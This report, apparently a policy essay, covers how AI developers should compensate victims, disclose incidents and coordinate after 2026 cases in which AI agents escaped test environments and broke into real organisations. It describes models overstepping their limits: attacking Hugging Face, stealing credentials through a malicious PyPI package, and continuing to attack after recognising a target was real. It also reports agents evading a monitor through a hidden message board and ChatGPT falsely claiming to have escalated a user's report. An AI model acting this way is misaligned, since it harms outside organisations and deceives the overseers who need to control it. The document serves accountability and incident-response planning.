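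Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called OpenAI constructive and welcomed its engagement. But only the dedicated support was specifically for the agencies OpenAI's models had accessed. The taskforce mainly contributes to policy, and the credits are for the whole country.

OpenAI describes the fund as subsidised access to its own security models and products, along with training, technical support and partnerships. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) makes it sound like cash by describing it as a way to finance stronger cyber defences. OpenAI announced the fund a week before it notified Services Australia and already planned to extend it to partner countries, so Australia might have received credits without any breach. In the United States, OpenAI says every verified government body can get Daybreak Blue at half price,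 whether or not an agent has entered its systems.

Credits can still be useful. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, along with access to Daybreak and technical help. OpenAI says staff used this support to find weaknesses and test repairs without interrupting the water supply. Services Australia, whose portal had a flaw, might want to use credits to search for others.

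Redress should bring a victim closer to where it was before the incident, and product credits may not do that. Suppose an agency spends $40,000 on overtime and outside testers, and the developer gives it $40,000 in credits. The agency still has to cover the $40,000 from its own budget, and the credits are worth that much only if it would have bought the product anyway. The credits probably cost the developer less than their face value, and the developer may gain a customer.

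Equifax, an American credit bureau, made a similar offer after a 2017 breach exposed data on about 147 million people. It gave them a free year of its own monitoring service, under terms that restricted users' right to sue. Equifax removed that clause after protests. Under a settlement two years later, victims could get four years of monitoring from Experian, a competitor.

After a ChatGPT outage of about 16 hours in 2025, OpenAI refunded Korean subscribers about 6.4 per cent of a month's fee, or $1.29 on a $20 plan, according to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Begins Compensation for 16-Hour ChatGPT Outage... 6.4% Monthly Subscription Refund*. The outage lasted about 2 per cent of a month, so the refund was fairly generous. A non-customer whose server an AI agent has entered has no subscription to refund, but can bill the developer.

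Credits are a reasonable extra, but they count as redress only if the victim could have chosen money instead. A developer could repay documented repair costs up to, say, $50,000 per organisation. Paying 100 organisations the maximum would cost $5 million, about what OpenAI spends on ten days of searching its records. At the Sydney hearing, OpenAI's Jason Kwon suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites, Information Age reported. This is good advice because criminals can use agents too, but a developer whose agent has just exposed a weakness should expect to pay for some of the work.

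### People harmed through chatbots

There is little public evidence that developers help injured users or bereaved families outside litigation. Their public responses to deaths have mostly been condolences and product changes such as parental controls. No frontier developer appears to have announced a compensation fund or a counselling service for these families. Settlements are usually confidential, so some developers may have made offers that never became public. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, agreed to settle lawsuits brought by several families on undisclosed terms.

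Affected users may struggle even to reach a person at the AI company. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian, spent about 300 hours in conversations with ChatGPT that convinced him he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. When he tried to report this, the chatbot falsely told him it had passed the conversation to OpenAI's staff. According to Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who analysed the case, Brooks then contacted customer support and received automated messages before he reached a person.

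Once a family sues, contact with the company can become hostile. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. In October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's lawyers had asked for a list of people who attended his memorial service. Lawyers may want such a list to find witnesses, but the request is painful for grieving parents, especially if nobody else at the company has been in touch.

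Families may also need the conversations to understand what happened. In August 2025, a Connecticut man killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions and that OpenAI refused to provide the full chat history. A developer has to consider the privacy of the dead and of people they wrote about. To do so, it could publish a procedure in which relatives or executors prove their authority, staff remove other people's private details, and the family receives a copy of the conversations within 30 days.

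A developer often cannot know in the first week whether its chatbot contributed to a death. It can pay for counselling anyway, because a dozen sessions cost little and the family needs them whatever the cause. Human counsellors from an independent service should provide them, since few families would want to confide in the company or in another chatbot.

### Lessons from air crashes and data breaches

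American airlines have had to help families on these terms since 1996. After several crashes in the mid-1990s, relatives complained that they could not get through by phone and waited too long to learn who had been on board. Congress responded with the Aviation Disaster Family Assistance Act, under which each airline has to file a plan with the government. The airline has to promise, among other things, to:

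- publicise a free phone number and provide staff to answer it
- notify families before it releases passengers' names, in person where possible
- help relatives travel to the crash site and look after them there
- consult them about remains and return belongings
- pay an independent charity, in practice the American Red Cross, for the support it provides

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates the crash, coordinates the help for families and tries to brief them before it briefs the press. Lawyers may not approach families uninvited for 45 days after the crash. Families receive this help regardless of who was at fault, and can still claim compensation.

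The law's effect on recovery is hard to measure, because no one would withhold support from half the families as an experiment. But its duties are specific enough for a regulator to tell when an airline has failed to meet them and to fine it, which would not be possible with a promise of "dedicated support". When an Asiana Airlines jet crashed in San Francisco in July 2013 with 291 passengers on board, the airline took almost a day to publicise a phone number for families and five days to contact all of them. The Department of Transportation fined it $500,000.

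After data breaches, American companies usually offer credit monitoring, a service that alerts people when someone seems to be opening an account in their name. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, concluded in 2017 and 2019 that these services have some benefits but do little to prevent fraud. They cannot stop a thief from using an existing bank card or a stolen medical record.

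Few people use the credit monitoring and insurance they are offered after a data breach. In 2015 the US federal personnel office discovered that hackers had stolen records on about 22 million people, and later provided monitoring and up to $5 million of insurance for each of them. By late 2018 only about 3 million had signed up, and the insurance had paid 61 people an average of about $1,800. A credit freeze, which stops most lenders from opening new accounts, is free in the United States and protects better against that type of fraud.

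Airlines provide the better model for deaths and serious injuries, because they have to give families a human contact and practical help. Doing the same for every complaint about a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would be difficult, because the company has no passenger list and would have to check thousands of claims that its product had caused distress. A developer could start by offering this help in cases of death or hospital admission, and give other users a staffed helpline. For exposed data, the remedy should match what the agent took. Credit monitoring won't help someone whose conversations about an abusive partner have appeared online. That person may need help moving house.

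### Liability and apologies

Lawyers often warn companies against helping victims, because a court might treat the help as an admission of fault. Standard American liability insurance also discourages help, since a company that makes payments without its insurer's consent usually has to bear the cost itself, except for first aid. The Next Web notes that OpenAI also had a commercial reason not to pay Hugging Face $100 million, because the payment would have set a price for a type of accident that is likely to happen again.

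The law gives helpful companies more protection than this advice implies. In California, plaintiffs cannot prove a company liable by pointing to money or services it provided for humanitarian reasons. A US federal rule similarly protects payments for medical care. In England, an apology or an offer of treatment or other redress is not in itself an admission of negligence. New South Wales protects apologies in most civil cases, even when they admit fault. California protects only the sympathy in an apology, so a company can safely say "we are sorry for your loss" there, but plaintiffs may be able to use a statement like "our test was badly designed" against it.

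Apology laws alone don't seem to reduce lawsuits. Most American states have one, usually for doctors. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) found that these laws did not make surgeons less likely to face a claim, and that other doctors became more likely to be sued. An apology may alert patients to a mistake without giving them anything for it. But an earlier study, *Does Sorry Work?* (Ho and Liu, 2011), found faster settlements and smaller payments in the most severe cases.

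The results look better when an institution also investigates and offers money. The University of Michigan's hospitals began doing this in 2001. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month per 100,000 patient encounters. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme may explain only part of the drop. Still, the hospitals admitted mistakes without causing the increase in lawsuits that lawyers had feared.

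A no-fault fund goes further, because claimants do not have to prove that anyone was careless. The United States has had one for vaccine injuries since 1988, financed by a small tax on each dose. Claimants still have to show that the vaccine caused the injury, unless the injury is on an official list, and many have waited years for a decision. Proving the cause would be even harder for a suicide after conversations with a chatbot. A fund would work better for break-ins, where logs can show what an agent did, and it could pay victims when nobody can identify the developer. To keep developers careful, the fund could charge more to those with more incidents.

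Developers do not need a new law to start. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, the company put $50 million into a fund in 2019, and independent administrators paid each family $144,500. Families kept their right to sue. An AI developer could make a smaller offer in the same spirit:

> We will repay the cost of checking and repairing your systems, up to $50,000, within 30 days of receiving your receipts. If you are injured or bereaved, we will also pay for 12 sessions with a counsellor you choose, and we will not ask what you discussed. You do not have to use our products, keep this offer secret or give up any legal claim. We make this offer without deciding who was at fault, and we may deduct what we pay for repairs from any later compensation for the same costs. [Name] can answer your questions at [number].

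The legal lead should agree the wording with the insurer before an incident, because that negotiation could take weeks. Nobody should attach a waiver of legal claims to emergency help, because a victim whose child has just died, or whose business has just lost a week's trade, is poorly placed to judge what a claim is worth.

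## Telling the public

Some people need to know about an incident even if it didn't affect them. Other developers may use the same software, customers have to decide whether to trust the product, and lawmakers have to judge whether the rules are working. A developer cannot write to all of them individually, so it has to publish an account.

In July 2026 one public account led to another. Hugging Face's notice led OpenAI to contact the company. OpenAI's own statement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its past security tests, and within three days it found that its models had broken into three organisations. The two it managed to reach had not noticed, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), so they might never have known about the break-ins if OpenAI had not published its statement.

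### When to speak

A developer should tell victims about an incident before it tells the public, and it may have to delay the public notice while someone fixes a weakness that others could exploit. As with private notices, it should not delay the public notice until it knows the cause.

A developer could tell the public within three days of confirming that its AI system entered an outsider's computers or seriously harmed someone. The named executive could extend this to two weeks if publication would endanger someone. If people have to act, for example by changing a password, the developer should tell the public at once. Unwanted posts and failed break-ins can go into a monthly list.

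Google, by contrast, did not think it had to disclose publicly that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It had a reasonable case. Google said the model did no damage and stopped once it identified the companies as real, and that all three companies knew about the break-ins, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).

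Google could have released those facts in a short and fairly reassuring statement in early August, when Anthropic and Meta were disclosing similar cases. It confirmed the break-ins only in September, after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal, and by then it had to answer for the delay as well. Fischer and Presta use the case as an example of companies deciding for themselves what to report.

### Six disclosures compared

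| Disclosure (2026) | When the company knew | Days to publication | Who broke the news | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's notice, 16 July | Earlier the same week | About 3 | Hugging Face | The attacker, the model, whether customer data was affected |
| OpenAI's statement, 21 July | 20 July (first alert 19 July) | 1 | Hugging Face for the attack, OpenAI for its own role | The attack's dates, the agents' message board, the warnings in May and June |
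| Anthropic's account, 30 July | 24 July | 6 | Anthropic | The victims' names, the transcripts |
| Meta's statement, 5 August | Probably 27–31 July | 5 to 9 | Meta, in a statement to the press | The victim's name, a full account of what happened |
| OpenAI's technical report, 26 August | 20 July | 37 | OpenAI | The instructions it gave the agents, one organisation's name |
| Google's statement, 18 September | 27–31 July | 49 to 53 | The Wall Street Journal | The victims' names, a technical report |

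The dates for Meta and Google are estimates. On 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular, the contractor that ran the tests, about its findings. Irregular says it notified the relevant developers in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Meta may have found its own case earlier.

Sources disagree on two other dates. *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026) dates Meta's statement to Thursday 6 August, but CBS News published *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* late on Wednesday. Fortune dates Hugging Face's detailed post-mortem to 29 July, although OpenAI had already linked to it in an update dated 28 July.

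Measuring disclosure time from discovery also makes companies that were slow to look for incidents seem prompt. Anthropic published six days after finding its cases, but the earliest dated from April. A public statement should therefore give the dates of both the incident and its discovery.

Anthropic's account was the most informative of the first statements. The company gave the number of test runs it had searched (141,006), described each intrusion, explained why it was withholding most transcripts, and admitted that one model kept attacking after recognising that its target was real. The weakest part is the ending, where Anthropic lists how its incidents differed from OpenAI's. Some of the differences are real, but a company disclosing its own failure is badly placed to make the comparison.

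### OpenAI's five weeks

Thirty-six days passed between OpenAI's first statement and its technical report, and critics wanted details much sooner. On 24 July, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who said the company should share "far more details" so that others could learn from the case. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had since left, asked for a detailed transcript and wanted to know whether the agent in charge had known about the hacking. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research posted 13 points to explore, including whether the two models had colluded.

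OpenAI answered that it was still conducting a thorough review, with outside advisers and oversight from a board committee, and would publish a report at the end. In the meantime, on 28 July, it named the software that the agents had exploited and disclosed the four accounts on other services. A day later it announced the outside investigation by METR and Redwood, Greenblatt's organisation. On 5 August, at the security conference Black Hat, OpenAI staff described the agents' message board.

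Five weeks was a reasonable time for OpenAI's full report, because the company had to reconstruct the work of hundreds of agents. The security company CrowdStrike took 18 days to publish a root cause analysis after a single faulty update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, but it published a preliminary review after five days.

OpenAI could have done something similar. On 24 July neither company had given the exact dates of the attack. The most important omission was that staff had seen the message board in late May, which OpenAI disclosed only on 26 August. The sighting means that OpenAI had missed a warning, rather than being taken by surprise. Investigators may have needed time to find out about it, but once they had, there was little reason to save it for the final report.

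OpenAI also promised its report "in the coming weeks", which gave critics no date to hold it to. Critics could easily have checked a promise of a basic timeline by 31 July and a full report by 31 August, and OpenAI would apparently have met the August deadline.

The report still omitted the exact prompt that researchers gave the agents, as *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) pointed out. It also had none of the code that Hugging Face had included in its own account. Without the prompt, readers cannot tell whether anyone told the agents which systems were off limits. Anthropic had disclosed that its own prompts set no such limits.

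### Underplayed or overstated

Two days after OpenAI's first statement, Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, raised the opposite charges that OpenAI had played down the incident and that it had exaggerated it. The statement itself contains evidence for both.

OpenAI titled its announcement "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", which makes Hugging Face sound like a collaborator rather than the victim. OpenAI also wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", but the team had discovered only the activity on OpenAI's own network, not the break-in.

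OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", wrote of "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and encouraged other defenders to apply for access to its models. A sceptic could read this as an advertisement for a product powerful enough to be dangerous.

The charge of overstatement now looks weak. The technical report describes several previously unknown software flaws that the agents found and combined, and Hugging Face had independently called the attack unlike anything it had handled before. The charge of underplaying is stronger, because OpenAI said much more about what its models could do than about its own failure to control them. Developers can check a draft for this imbalance by underlining the sentences about the model's abilities and those about their own mistakes, then comparing the two.

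### What experiments have found

Trial lawyers sometimes reveal a weakness in their own case before the other side can, a tactic they call stealing thunder. In *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993) gave 257 students one of three versions of a criminal trial. Some never heard a damaging fact about the defendant, some heard it from the prosecution, and some heard it first from the defence. The fact did less harm when the defence raised it first. A second experiment, with 148 students and a civil case, had a similar result.

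The tactic also seems to work for companies. Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005) found in *Stealing Thunder* that people rated a company as more credible when it broke the news of its own crisis. Those who found it more credible also thought the crisis less severe. In an experiment with about 140 people, Claeys and Cauberghe (2012) varied who broke the news and whether the company tried to repair its reputation or simply gave the facts. Repair efforts helped when someone else had broken the news, but giving the facts was enough when the company had spoken first.

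Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003) found that the advantage of disclosing a problem first disappeared when the opposing lawyer told jurors that the other side was using the tactic on them. Claeys, Cauberghe and Pandelaere (2016) tracked eye movements and found that people paid less attention to bad press about a company that had already disclosed the problem. That benefits the company more than the public, which needs to read the later, more complete story.

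Research on apologies is also mixed. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Kim, Ferrin and colleagues showed participants a job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return, either through ignorance of the rules or on purpose. An apology restored more trust than a denial after the honest mistake, but a denial worked better after the accusation of dishonesty. If evidence of guilt emerged later, though, an apology was more effective. In a 2006 follow-up, Kim and colleagues found that people who apologised for a failure of competence regained more trust when they took all the blame than when they shared it.

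A company may not need to make a full apology to protect its reputation. Coombs and Holladay (2008) found that expressions of sympathy and offers of compensation worked about as well.

Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested how admitting uncertainty affects trust. Their five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, involved 5,780 people in total. Giving a numerical range around a figure reduced trust in it only slightly, while vague verbal warnings reduced it more. "Between two and five companies" is therefore probably better than "a number of companies".

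These findings only moderately support early disclosure by AI developers. Most of the crisis experiments used invented cases and measured opinions within minutes. They tested a single piece of bad news, whereas OpenAI had to publish one disclosure after another for months. They also measured what people thought of the company rather than effects on public safety.

The advice on denial is the least applicable to AI developers. A developer that denies everything when accused of recklessness, as the accountant study might seem to recommend, runs a high risk of being contradicted by evidence, because its logs and staff messages may end up in court. The advice on blame is more useful, because an escape from a test is mostly a failure of competence. Meta attributed its incident to a "misconfiguration" during Irregular's testing. Anthropic used the same contractor but wrote that it was approaching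 the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which the research suggests is the better choice.

### Two chatbot failures in 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that led ChatGPT to flatter users and agree with bad ideas. Users complained publicly, and the company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI told users that it was restoring an earlier version and that it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

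Many readers found this thin, and on 2 May OpenAI published a much longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The company explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the training signal that had limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update because its other results looked good. It later called this decision "the wrong call" and admitted it should have announced the update.

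The second account is a good model for AI developers. Within a week, users knew the likely cause, the warning that the company had overruled and what it planned to change. However, the account omitted advice for people who had already acted on ChatGPT's flattery, for instance by stopping a medicine.

xAI had a more offensive failure to explain. On 8 July 2025 its chatbot Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X, the social network. xAI said that day that it was removing the posts. On 12 July it apologised for Grok's "horrific behavior" and blamed a change to the code around the chatbot, which had been active for 16 hours. The change had restored old instructions that told Grok not to fear offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. xAI quoted the instructions, said it had removed them, and promised to publish the new ones.

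The apology was prompt and unusually specific, but xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model. That is hard to accept fully, because a well-trained model should not praise Hitler just because it was told to be blunt. The historian Angus Johnston also disputed the idea that users had led Grok to make antisemitic remarks, citing a widely shared exchange in which Grok introduced the antisemitism itself.

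xAI had also promised better controls in May 2025, after Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. In July it did not explain why those controls had failed. A second apology for a similar fault needs to deal with the promises in the first.

### Who speaks and who corrects

The chief executive should accept responsibility, and someone who has read the logs should answer technical questions. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that after OpenAI's statement, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on social media that the company had had "a significant security incident". Two days later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, met journalists at a round table and avoided their questions about the incident because the investigation was ongoing. OpenAI would have done better to bring an investigator who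 could separate what the company knew from what it didn't.

Executives should not explain the cause of an incident on their personal accounts before the company does. On 9 July 2025 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts, which made the users sound responsible. Three days later the company put most of the blame on its own instructions to Grok.

All facts should go on one public page that every spokesperson refers to. Staff need to memorize its address or copy it from an approved message. After Equifax's 2017 breach, the company's support account repeatedly sent customers to an imitation of its help site, which a software engineer had built to show how easy the real site was to fake.

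The first public account of an incident will almost certainly contain errors. On 21 July OpenAI described the more capable of its two models as "pre-release", which suggested that customers would soon be using it. A week later it said the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. OpenAI added this in a dated update at the top of the page and left the original text below, so readers could compare them. But it labelled the change an update rather than a correction, and anyone who read only the original text would still be misled.

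Anthropic clearly labelled its correction even though it had only given the wrong name for the test in the Hugging Face incident. A good correction is a note beside the wrong sentence, with the right information and an explanation of how the developer learned of the mistake. If the error could have led people to do something unsafe, the developer should publicise the correction as widely as the original.

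### What to withhold

Published details can help attackers. Bilge and Dumitraş (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, used data from 11 million computers to study attacks on previously unknown software flaws. They found that the number of attacks using a flaw rose by up to 100,000 times after it became public. Publication can also speed up repairs. Arora and colleagues (2010) found that disclosing a flaw made a software company almost two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment.

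AI agents also use what people publish. According to OpenAI, on 19 July its agents found a public exploit for a recent Linux flaw, adapted it and used it to take control of a machine. Other agents had read the research paper and code for ExploitGym to learn how the scoring worked. A developer that explains exactly how its agents evaded a monitor may therefore help later agents do the same.

Security researchers usually deal with this by delaying publication of the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw and usually waits another 30 days after the fix so that users can install it. Since July 2025, it has also announced the affected product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw to the maker, so people learn early that a problem exists but not how to exploit it.

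AI developers can do the same:

| Withhold | Publish in the meantime | Until |
|---|---|---|
| How the agent used an unrepaired flaw | That a flaw exists, and any safe precautions | The maker releases a repair, or 90 days pass |
| Passwords and access keys | How many the agent took, and for what kind of service | Permanently |
| Victims' names | How many there are, and in which sectors | They agree |
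| Full agent transcripts | Short extracts and a summary | Staff have removed dangerous and private material |
| How the agent evaded monitoring | Whether the monitoring failed, and for how long | The developer has fixed and tested it |

Hugging Face followed this approach on 16 July. It described the two weaknesses the intruder had used, but only after closing them. OpenAI did not name the vulnerable software in its first statement, and its full report refers to one affected platform only as "Organization 1".

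The risk of helping attackers does not justify withholding the date of an incident, the number of victims or the fact that staff missed a warning. Those details embarrass the developer but are of almost no use to an attacker. For each item it withholds, the developer should write down who could misuse it and how. If nobody can do so, the developer should include the item in its public statement.

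### A first public statement

The statement below is for an incident that the developer cannot yet explain. The reason for each sentence follows it.

1. *On [date], an AI model that we were testing entered the computer systems of at least two other companies without permission.* The sentence puts the developer's own model first and leaves room for more victims. "Security incident" would hide who did what.
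2. *We discovered this on [date], when [company] contacted us, and stopped the test that day.* Readers can work out the delay for themselves, and the company that noticed gets the credit.
3. *We have told both companies, and we are not naming them without their consent.* Other companies can infer that they are not among the known victims.
4. *The model copied passwords, and we do not yet know whether it copied personal data.* The known harm comes before the uncertainty, so the second half cannot soften the first.
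5. *We do not know why it did this.* An early guess about motive is likely to be wrong, and journalists will repeat it for months.
6. *The model is not available to the public, and we had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test.* Customers learn that they are not using this model. They also learn that switching off the safeguards was the developer's decision.
7. *We have found no sign that our customers' data was involved, and we have checked [systems] but not yet [systems].* A reassurance is useful only if readers know how far the search has gone.
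8. *We are withholding the method of entry until the software's maker has repaired the flaw, or until [date] at the latest.* The developer gives a reason for its silence and a date when it ends.
9. *We were responsible for containing this model, we failed, and we are sorry.* The developer can accept this much before it knows the cause. The legal lead should check the wording, but shifting the blame to a contractor would weaken it.
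10. *We will post an update on this page at [time and date], even if we have learned nothing new, and a full report by [date].* Journalists and customers know when to come back, and can tell if the developer has broken its promise.
11. *If any of this proves wrong, we will mark the correction here and leave the original wording visible.* Staff will find it easier to admit an error if the company has already said how it will do so.

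The statement does not quote any victim. Hugging Face's chief executive supplied a quotation for OpenAI's statement and thanked the company for its collaboration. He was free to do so, but a smaller victim that depends on the developer for records and money might find it hard to refuse a request for a quotation. Victims can publish their own views at any time.

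## Coordinating with other AI companies

Frontier developers hire the same testing firms, run the same outside software and train their models in similar ways, so a fault found at one company may already exist at its competitors. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their test environment through a flaw in another company's software, and any developer using that software may have had the same flaw.

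One company's agent can also help another's to misbehave. In late July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran a hacking exercise with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI disclosed in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026) that its GPT-5.6 Sol had found and used an access token for GitHub, a site that hosts code. Anthropic's agent had left the token in public view. The Institute examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

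### One contractor, four developers

Irregular is a startup that tests models' hacking skills for their developers before release. In one of its tests, the model plays a malicious employee who tries to steal data from a company's database. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company and checked that no real company used it, but they missed a little-known website with the same name. The test machines also had internet access that the developers did not expect. Most runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful, models from several developers attacked the real website.

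Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes all the developers' public disclosures to this one scenario. Anthropic's account is hard to reconcile with this, because its three incidents came from three different scenarios, and only the first involved the unlucky name. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it, including one at a security company, whose credentials the model then stole. In the third, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. Cutting the internet connection would have prevented all three incidents, but a better name would have prevented only the first.

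*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) argues that the problem was managing a supplier, rather than four companies losing control of four models. That is mostly right about the containment failure. But the models behaved differently once they had signs that a target was real, so each developer still had to examine its own model.

| Date (2026) | Who learned what |
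|---|---|
| April and May | Models from Anthropic and Google break into real systems. The developers and Irregular do not notice. |
| 21 July | Anthropic learns of the Hugging Face incident from OpenAI's public statement. |
| Thursday 23 July | Anthropic starts searching its records and stops its hacking tests. |
| Friday 24 July | Anthropic has found all three of its incidents. |
| Monday 27 July | Anthropic tells Irregular and contacts the victims. |
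| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI that its models were involved too. |
| End of July | Irregular tells Google and, by its own account, every other developer concerned. |

Constantin dates all the break-ins to May, but Anthropic dates its earliest to April and is the better source for its own tests.

### Whether a warning would have helped

The break-ins in the table happened two or three months before July, so a faster warning that month could not have prevented them. A warning in April might have spared Google's three victims in May, because Irregular could have closed the connection, but nobody had noticed anything by then.

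The failure was also rare enough for one company to miss. Anthropic found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer that runs 10,000 tests has about a 35 per cent chance of seeing at least one break-in, while four such developers together have about an 82 per cent chance. These figures would hold only if all the models behaved alike, which they do not, but they show why companies should pool their findings.

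OpenAI had the best chance to give an early warning. In late May, its staff saw an agent reach the internet without permission. If OpenAI had told other developers within a week, and Anthropic had searched its records as quickly as it later did, Anthropic could have notified its victims about seven weeks sooner. Their stolen credentials might have been usable throughout those seven weeks. But OpenAI did not pass the warning to the right people in its own company, so it could not warn anyone else.

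Even a weekend's delay matters. Anthropic found its cases on a Friday and told Irregular on the Monday. Irregular usually completes a set of tests in 48 to 72 hours, so another developer could have run a whole set in between with the connection still open, though there is no sign that one did.

The UK AI Security Institute began its exercise on the Saturday of that weekend. It had given the agents internet access on purpose, so a warning about open connections would not have changed its plans, but a more specific warning might have. Anthropic had just learned that its prompts set no limits on where a model could look for its target, and the Institute had not told its agents how they could use the internet. One extra sentence in the prompt might have prevented some of the 19 incidents that followed. The Institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about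 an hour, but it did not tell OpenAI until 3 August.

A warning helps only if the recipient acts on it. In October, agents run by another testing firm, Trajectory Labs, attacked the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, after the firm gave them an impossible task. The AI Incident Database records that they reached the site again in a later test that nobody had approved. By then, the Irregular cases had been public for more than two months.

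### A warning for the same day

A contractor in Irregular's position knows which other customers used the faulty test, but its contracts probably oblige it to keep their business confidential. *Irregular Won't Reveal If More AI Labs Were Hit by Same Evaluation* (Mercer, 2026) reports that on 7 August the company would not say whether more developers were affected. Irregular waited for its customers' statements before giving its own account of the incidents, so the slowest customer could delay information for everyone else.

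Developers' contracts should require the contractor to warn every customer that used the same test no more than 24 hours after it learns of a containment failure, without naming the customer that found the failure. The contractor should also have to stop the test for everyone until it has found the fault.

The developer that discovers the problem can send its own warning on the same day:

> One of our models reached the internet during [name], a test we believed was isolated. [Contractor] ran the test with [software and version]. If you use any of these, please stop the test, check [connection], and search your runs since [date] for traffic to outside addresses. We do not know the full cause or whether your models are affected. You may pass this to staff and contractors who need it, but please do not publish it before [date]. [Name] can answer questions at [number].

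It leaves out the model's name and abilities, since another company can close a connection without knowing either.

The companies also need to agree on who tells the victim. The owner of the affected website could have received separate notices from several developers and Irregular, each describing a different part of the damage, or no notice at all if each company assumed another had sent one. The company that first identifies the victim should send the notice at once, and the others should give their records to the same contact. The usual sign that this has failed is that a victim asks one developer about another's model and gets no answer.

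### Finding out whose agent it is

Hugging Face was unsure who had attacked it for about a week, from detecting the intrusion a few days before its public notice to hearing privately from OpenAI on 20 July. Most accounts say five days, counting from the notice to OpenAI's public admission.

Hugging Face's logs did not identify the model used in the attack. Cameron writes in *The five-day gap* that the company's chief executive suspected a frontier developer because the attack was so sophisticated, but could not prove it. Cameron lists decisions that may depend on who was responsible, including what to tell customers and insurers, whether to involve the police and whether the law requires a report. A victim may have to make all of these decisions before it knows whether the attack came from a criminal, a foreign government or a laboratory test.

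The victim could get an answer faster by asking every developer the same question. It would attach the following data:

| Data | Why the developer needs it |
|---|---|
| Start and end of the activity, in universal time | It narrows the search and avoids confusion between time zones. |
| Addresses that the intruder used or sent data to, including storage accounts | The developer can compare them with its own network and with its agents' outside traffic. |
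| Hashes of files the intruder left, names of accounts it created, unusual lines of code | An agent may attack through somebody else's machine, so the address alone can point to an innocent company. |
| Access keys the intruder used, after the victim has cancelled them | A developer can search its transcripts for the exact key, and a cancelled key no longer opens anything. |

The victim should not send working passwords, customer data or details of a weakness it has not fixed. Hashing a password does not make it safe to send, because anyone who obtains the hash can hash common passwords and look for a match.

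The message itself could read:

> An intruder that behaved like an AI agent entered our systems between [time] and [time]. Please keep all your records for this period. Compare the attached list with your training runs, tests, staff use, contractors' tests and customers' use. Confirm within 2 hours that a person has read this. Within 24 hours, answer "match", "possible match", "no match" or "cannot search" for each of the five, and stop any activity that matches. Send a final answer, signed by a named executive, within 72 hours. We will not treat a match as an admission of fault.

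American phone companies already have a similar deadline. When an industry group traces an illegal automated call, each company that carried the call has 24 hours to report where it came from. An AI developer has more records to search, but it can answer most queries from a list of the outside addresses its agents have contacted.

Such a query might have limited the Hugging Face incident. Hugging Face's investigators found the address of an OpenAI server, but the date they found it is not public. If they had it by 16 July and OpenAI had answered within a day, OpenAI could have stopped its agents on 17 July, two days before the agents took over machines on OpenAI's own research network.

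A competitor could pose as a victim and send the query to learn about secret tests, so a national cybersecurity agency should verify the sender and forward the message. If a developer finds that the agent belongs to one of its customers, it should stop the activity, keep the records and confirm the match, but give the customer's name only to authorities with a legal right to it. If the intruder used a model that anyone can download, the model's developer will have no records of the activity. Honest "no match" answers would still help the victim by making it more likely that the intruder used such a model.

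A dishonest answer is harder to prevent. An executive who has to sign the answer has a personal reason to check it, and a court can later examine the records the company has to keep.

### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

The Frontier Model Forum is the obvious host for such a system, because developers already exchange confidential information through it. Its six members signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025, which covers three subjects:

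- weaknesses in models, such as ways of getting round their safeguards
- threats, meaning attempts by outsiders to steal or manipulate models
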